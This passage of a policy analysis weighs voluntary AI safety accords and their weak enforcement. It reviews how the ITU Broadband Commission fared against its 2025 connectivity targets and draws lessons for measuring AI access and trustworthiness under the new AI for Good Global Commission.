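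*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Duball reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce the accord. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters, "It is that this is a start."

The main objection came from Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, who argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also concluded that the pact would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to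 the race between developers would reduce the harm.

The accord has supporters outside the industry. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step", but one that left questions open. Its defenders can fairly say that, with Congress deadlocked, the realistic alternative that autumn was no federal action. Regulators could also learn from voluntary audits which tests work before anyone writes them into law.

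The critics have the better argument on enforcement. A company can choose a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor sees or keep the findings private. Competitors can't police each other well because they cannot inspect each other's systems and may all prefer lenient checks. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly questioned whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight.

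Existing law may supply some of the missing pressure. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. Duball noted that Trump left the agency out when he listed the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI. Private lawsuits may also add pressure. A proposed class action accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident.

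The accord also matters to the Commission because it covers Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which have no seats on the panel. Jensen Huang, a Commission member, said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one".

Six weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems. The French group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Governments backed the initiative with their own statement, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). AI companies were willing to sign voluntary texts that autumn, but the Commission had not published one.

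### Which promises are more likely to be kept

No study has compared similar promises with and without particular safeguards, so the lessons from these cases are tentative. The evidence is clearest for deadlines. The Seoul deadline prompted several companies to publish their first frameworks, although eight signatories missed it. Specific wording lets people establish that a company has failed to keep a promise, but it does not ensure that the company will act, as OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge shows. When companies do not report, people can conclude little about what they have done, as the low scores on model security show.

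Outside checks are the least tested of these features in AI. They should matter most where companies have good reasons to keep information secret, as with model security, because an auditor can confirm that protections exist without publishing the details.

| Feature | Does the Commission have it? |
|---|---|
| Specific wording | In part. Calls to action must include "concrete initiatives", but the Commission has not defined the term. |
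| Deadlines | No. The annual summit could provide one. |
| Public reporting | No. The website offers updates on "reports" but does not oblige members to report. |
| Outside checks | No. The Commission has announced no auditor or independent reviewer. |

The entries come from the AI for Good Global Commission's own description of its work. ITU could fill most of the gaps without asking member states for new powers. Under Resolution 214, the Secretary-General already had to report to the ITU Council every year on any AI activities. Unless the Doha conference removed that duty, Bogdan-Martin's 2027 report should cover the Commission. She could attach a list of each commissioner's promises and the status of each, and the Council's 48 governments could then question her about it in public.

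## Did the Broadband Commission, its model, deliver?

ITU has already run a panel with deadlines and yearly public reports, the Broadband Commission. It set seven targets for 2025, of which the world met one and missed four. Too few countries collect the data needed to judge the other two. Internet use grew greatly during the panel's 15 years, but it is hard to tell how much of this the panel caused.

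### How it worked

ITU and UNESCO founded the Broadband Commission in May 2010, after UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called for more effort to meet the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2015. The financial crisis also played a part, as many governments had put money for broadband (fast, always-on Internet access) into their stimulus plans, according to ITU and UNESCO's *The State of Broadband Advocacy Targets* (2025).

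According to the Broadband Commission, Kagame and Carlos Slim co-chaired the panel throughout, and it had around 50 members at a time and more than 170 over its life.

ITU and UNESCO listed 47 members of the Broadband Commission in June 2025. About 17 of them, or 36 per cent, came from companies, compared with 61 per cent on the new Commission. All of them had business interests in networks, satellites or the equipment for them. The list also included two university professors and Beeban Kidron of the 5Rights Foundation, which later signed the July letter about the lack of civil society on the new Commission. Six of the 47 are also founding members of the new Commission: Kagame, Bogdan-Martin and the heads of Bharti, MTN, Orange and ZTE.

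The Broadband Commission's members could not give governments orders and had no fund for building networks. Their main product was an annual report, *The State of Broadband*, which tracked progress and made more than 70 recommendations over 15 editions. Working groups produced over 300 more, on subjects such as data governance and small businesses, according to ITU's *Updates on the Activities of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development* (2025). ITU does not say there how many governments acted on the recommendations.

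The panel also set numerical targets for governments to adopt, starting with four in 2011 and adding one on gender equality in 2013. In January 2018, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, it expanded the list to seven and set a 2025 deadline, according to ITU (2021). *ITU and UNESCO See Steady Progress on Global Broadband Targets* (2018), from the British broadband news site ISPreview, called them "soft political targets". The Broadband Commission closed when the targets expired at the end of 2025.

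### The seven targets

The table shortens the wording in the Broadband Commission's *Achieving the 2025 Advocacy Targets*. The values are the latest from the Broadband Commission and ITU, except the middle figure for people online, which is calculated from ITU data.

| Target for 2025 | Latest value | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Every country has a funded broadband plan or strategy, or includes broadband in its definition of universal service | 167 countries had a plan or strategy in 2024 | No |
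| Basic broadband costs less than 2% of monthly income per head in low- and middle-income countries | 65 of 131 such countries met this in 2024, for mobile or fixed broadband | No |
| 75% of people are online worldwide, 65% in low- and middle-income countries and 35% in the least developed countries | 74%, about 69% and 34% in 2025 | No, except for the second part |
| 60% of young people and adults have basic digital skills | No global figure | Unknown |
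| 40% of the world's population uses digital financial services | 64% of people aged 15 and over in 2021 | Yes |
| Connectivity of small businesses improves by 50% in each sector | No global figure | Unknown |
| Women and men are equal on all the other targets | 74% of women and 79% of men were online in 2026 | No |

The one target that was met was easy to meet. A World Bank survey in 2017 had found that 52 per cent of adults made or received digital payments, which was nearly 40 per cent of the whole population even if no children did. The Broadband Commission therefore asked for almost no progress when it set the target in January 2018.

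The number of countries with a broadband plan fell slightly, from 170 in 2022 to 167 in 2024. ITU and UNESCO explain that some plans expired and that governments now prefer broader strategies for digital technology or AI. That is a reasonable explanation, but the count already includes other strategies that emphasise broadband. The count also doesn't show whether governments funded their plans, as the target required. It is uncertain too, because the Broadband Commission had earlier put the 2022 figure at 155.

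ITU and UNESCO say the world has achieved the affordability target for mobile broadband, but the target was for low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those still missed it in 2024. In November 2026, ITU put the median price of basic mobile broadband in the least developed countries at 6.1 per cent of monthly income per head. That price would have to fall by two-thirds to meet the target. Landlocked developing countries and small island states, taken as groups, met the target for the first time in 2026, a year late.

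The gender gap in internet use narrowed worldwide. Women's rate of internet use rose from 90 per cent of men's in 2019 to 94 per cent in 2024. In the least developed countries, it fell from 74 per cent of men's to 70 per cent over the same period. In Africa, 31 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men were online in 2025, according to *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population* in The Guardian (Nigeria).

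The two targets without a result have none because the panel chose them before anyone could measure them. To find out whether people have digital skills, researchers have to ask about specific tasks, such as changing privacy settings or checking whether information is reliable. Such surveys are expensive, and mostly rich countries run them. Only 22 countries supplied data on online safety skills in 2023. Online surveys also miss the people least able to use the Internet, and some respondents overrate their skills.

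Data on small businesses are just as patchy. In the European Union, 94 per cent of businesses with at least ten workers had fixed broadband in 2023. A survey of 3,325 tiny businesses in seven African countries found that about 7 per cent used the Internet for business, from 24 per cent in South Africa to 1 per cent in Rwanda. Without comparable figures for 2018 and 2025, nobody can tell whether their connectivity improved by half.

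The Register (2019), a technology news site, suspected that the Broadband Commission was proposing new ways to judge Internet access because it expected to miss its targets. Only 31 of the 99 countries with data met the affordability threshold at the time. The site was right that targets would be missed, but the Commission kept all seven and reported on them until the end. In June 2025, ITU and UNESCO said the targets "have not yet been achieved".

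ITU was less direct with its member states two months later. In its summary for a Council working group, it listed the gains on each subject and acknowledged only one missed target, the price of fixed broadband. ITU's *Broadband in 2025* (2025), an article for the general public, says that some targets "still need concerted efforts" but does not mention that their deadline was that month.

### How close the world came to getting online

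The Internet use target is the easiest to follow from start to finish. The starting values below are ITU's estimates for 2017, the year before the Broadband Commission set the target.

| | Online in 2017 | Target for 2025 | Online in 2025 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 48% | 75% | 74% | 1 point |
| Least developed countries | 17.5% | 35% | 34% | 1 point |
| Africa | 22% | None | 36% | 39 points below the world target |

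The world gained 26 of the 27 percentage points it needed in eight years, a shortfall of about 82 million people. It reached 76 per cent in 2026, passing the target a year late. The least developed countries almost doubled their share but missed their target by about 12 million people.

These margins are smaller than the errors in the data. In 2025, ITU raised its estimate of the share of the world online in 2024 from 68 to 71 per cent. For the least developed countries, ITU's first estimate for 2024 was 35 per cent, exactly the target. Its estimate for 2025 was 34 per cent, although it also found that the number of users was growing quickly.

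Another revision could turn that narrow miss into a success. ITU's estimate for low-income countries, many of which are also among the least developed, rose from 23 per cent in the 2025 edition of its statistics to 32 per cent in the 2026 edition. One year's growth is unlikely to explain that increase, so ITU has probably revised its older figures for some poor countries too.

An estimated 69 per cent of people in low- and middle-income countries were online in 2025, four points above the target for those countries. The estimate is based on ITU's count of 2.2 billion people offline that year, 96 per cent of whom lived in these countries, according to Giga. In rich countries, 94 per cent of people were online.

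ITU and UNESCO gave a much lower figure of 54 per cent for 2024, but it doesn't fit their other numbers. It would mean that about 61 per cent of the world was online that year, but they reported 68 per cent. The 54 per cent probably covers only lower-middle-income countries, a smaller group that has the same abbreviation and excludes China and Brazil.

Africa's progress shows the weakness of a worldwide target. The share of its people online rose by 14 points in eight years, and at that pace it would need another 22 years to reach 75 per cent. Yet the world as a whole came within a point of that target, because populous Asian countries weigh heavily in the average. The target for the least developed countries partly corrected for this, but it was set at 35 per cent, so meeting it would still have left almost two-thirds of their people offline.

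### Did the panel "deliver results"?

At the launch of the new Commission on 8 July, Kagame defended the Broadband Commission's record. According to allAfrica, he said it had "delivered results in the sense that every continent witnessed more connectivity", including Africa, where people had used the connections to provide new services. Benioff hoped the new Commission would have a similar impact.

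Munga was less favorable in her essay for Tech Policy Press three weeks later, concluding that "elevating an issue is not the same as closing a gap". She credits the Broadband Commission with shaping priorities and starting lasting projects such as Giga, but points out that it missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online.

Kagame and Munga both have their facts right, but neither of their tests shows what difference the panel made. Kagame's is too easy to pass, because connectivity would almost certainly have risen on every continent without the Broadband Commission. Munga's depends on how ambitious the targets were. If the panel had aimed for 70 per cent of the world instead of 75, it would have met its target with the same number of people online.

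The share of people online was already rising before 2010. ITU estimates that it grew from about 16 per cent in 2005 to 29 per cent in 2010, or 2.6 percentage points a year, and then by about 3 points a year over the next 15 years. Growth was slightly faster after 2010, but cheap smartphones spread over the same period, and the pandemic pushed work and school online. According to ITU's *Statistics*, 1.3 billion people came online between 2020 and 2025.

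Company decisions also had large effects. In 2016 Reliance, the Indian conglomerate run by Mukesh Ambani, launched the mobile network Jio with months of free data. Competitors had to cut their prices, and India soon had some of the cheapest mobile data in the world. Ambani now sits on the new Commission, but it would be unreasonable to credit a UN panel with these price cuts.

### What evidence would show an effect

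A researcher could trace one recommendation through a government. Suppose the Broadband Commission advised countries to cut taxes on cheap phones. If a finance ministry's papers cited that advice, the tax then fell, and phone ownership grew faster than in similar countries nearby, the commission would have a good claim to some of the credit. That claim would be stronger if officials had opposed the cut before a commissioner raised it with their president.

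Comparing countries that had a commissioner with those that didn't would be less convincing. Governments that already care about broadband are more likely to join such a panel, so they might do better anyway. Rwanda, for example, had made digital technology a national priority long before Kagame became co-chair.

*Planning for Progress*, a 2013 study by ITU, the Broadband Commission and Cisco, found that fixed broadband subscriptions, relative to population, were 8.7 percentage points higher in countries with a national broadband plan than in countries without one. After the researchers adjusted for income, urbanisation and competition, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Even that may overstate the effect of a plan, because a government keen enough to write one may also be better at carrying it out. ITU and the Commission were promoting such plans, and Cisco sold network equipment. The study also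 did not measure whether the Commission had persuaded any country to write a plan.

The panel's best claims to influence concern specific initiatives. ITU says the panel was "instrumental in catalyzing" Giga, the gender equality partnership EQUALS and a declaration on children's safety online. Giga is the most concrete of these, but mapping a school does not in itself give it an internet connection. Judging Giga's effect would require counting the schools it helped connect that a ministry or operator would not have connected anyway.

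The affordability target is another plausible success. A campaign group, the Alliance for Affordable Internet, had promoted the 2 per cent threshold before the Broadband Commission adopted it in 2018. By 2026 ITU described it as "widely recognized", and it gave regulators and campaigners in different countries a common benchmark. The panel probably helped spread it, although prices in the poorest countries remain far above it.

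In its founding text, the AI for Good Global Commission makes the bigger claim that the Broadband Commission "mobilized investments to advance universal connectivity", but it gives no amount and names no investor. Operators invest in networks every year because customers pay to use them, so to support this claim, ITU would have to identify projects that went ahead, or went ahead sooner, because of the Broadband Commission.

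The Broadband Commission probably helped to popularise some common goals and start a few useful projects, but there is little basis for crediting it with much of the growth in Internet use.

### What carries over to AI

Broadband was a favourable subject for a panel of this kind because internet use is simple to survey. The question "Have you used the Internet in the past three months?" means much the same in Togo as in Norway. Even so, ITU's estimate of the share of people online worldwide changed by three percentage points within a year.

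Some measures of AI access are nearly as simple, such as the share of researchers with enough computing power. The new Commission could set a target for one of them and report on it every year.

Trust in AI is more like the Broadband Commission's target for digital skills, which most countries never managed to measure. Surveys asking people whether they trust AI could mislead, and a target for public trust could reward companies for secrecy. For example, trust would fall if a company did the responsible thing and admitted that its AI agent had leaked patient records, but trust might hold up if the company hid the leak.

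It would be safer to measure whether AI systems deserve trust. For example, the Commission could track the share of companies' AI agents that an independent laboratory has tested, or how many days a company takes to disclose a serious failure. Governments and companies would first have to agree on what counts as a test or a serious failure, because the Commission's founding texts define neither.

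The faster pace of change in AI is another difficulty. The Broadband Commission set its targets in January 2018 and could still use them seven years later, because being online in 2025 meant roughly what it had meant in 2018. AI targets set that same month would have predated ChatGPT by almost five years and might well have left out chatbots. In June 2025 the Broadband Commission was still relying on a 2021 survey for digital payments, which was tolerable because payment habits change gradually, but a four-year-old survey of how people use AI would be close to useless.

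The Commission could deal with this by setting targets for one or two years at a time. Short deadlines suit projects such as testing a chatbot in ten languages better than they suit data centres and university courses, which take years to produce results.

Members' interests differ too. Nearly every new Internet user is a potential customer for a mobile operator, so the companies on the Broadband Commission could make money by pursuing its main goal. According to ITU, a UNESCO official said at the panel's anniversary meeting that 95 per cent of people lived within reach of broadband by July 2025.

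The companies had less reason or ability to solve the remaining problems. In Africa, mobile broadband networks cover 92 per cent of people, but only 28 per cent use mobile Internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. Many of the others can't afford a phone or lack the skills to use one. A 2020 survey cited by ITU and UNESCO found that the cheapest smartphone in Africa cost 63 per cent of average monthly income. An operator that cut its data prices by two-thirds to meet the affordability target might lose money on every customer.

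Something similar could happen with AI access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could make their models available in every country and declare success, while a nurse in rural Namibia still had no suitable phone, reliable electricity or training. The Commission would do better to count the people who use AI for something that matters to them than the countries where AI products are sold.

Even a count of users would not measure harm. The Broadband Commission's targets treated more Internet use as progress, but its 2025 report describes online abuse of girls, AI-generated fake nude images of schoolchildren, and scams. In one British survey, half of the people who had fallen for scams were in the group with the strongest digital skills, largely because they spent more time online. If the AI for Good Commission set a target for how many pupils use AI tutors, it would also need to check whether they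 were learning more.

Companies' interests would often conflict with the goal of building trust in AI. A mobile operator gains customers by connecting a village, whereas a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a competitor. The Broadband Commission's experience is therefore somewhat encouraging for joint projects on access, but the commission never had to ask most of its company members to hold back a profitable product.
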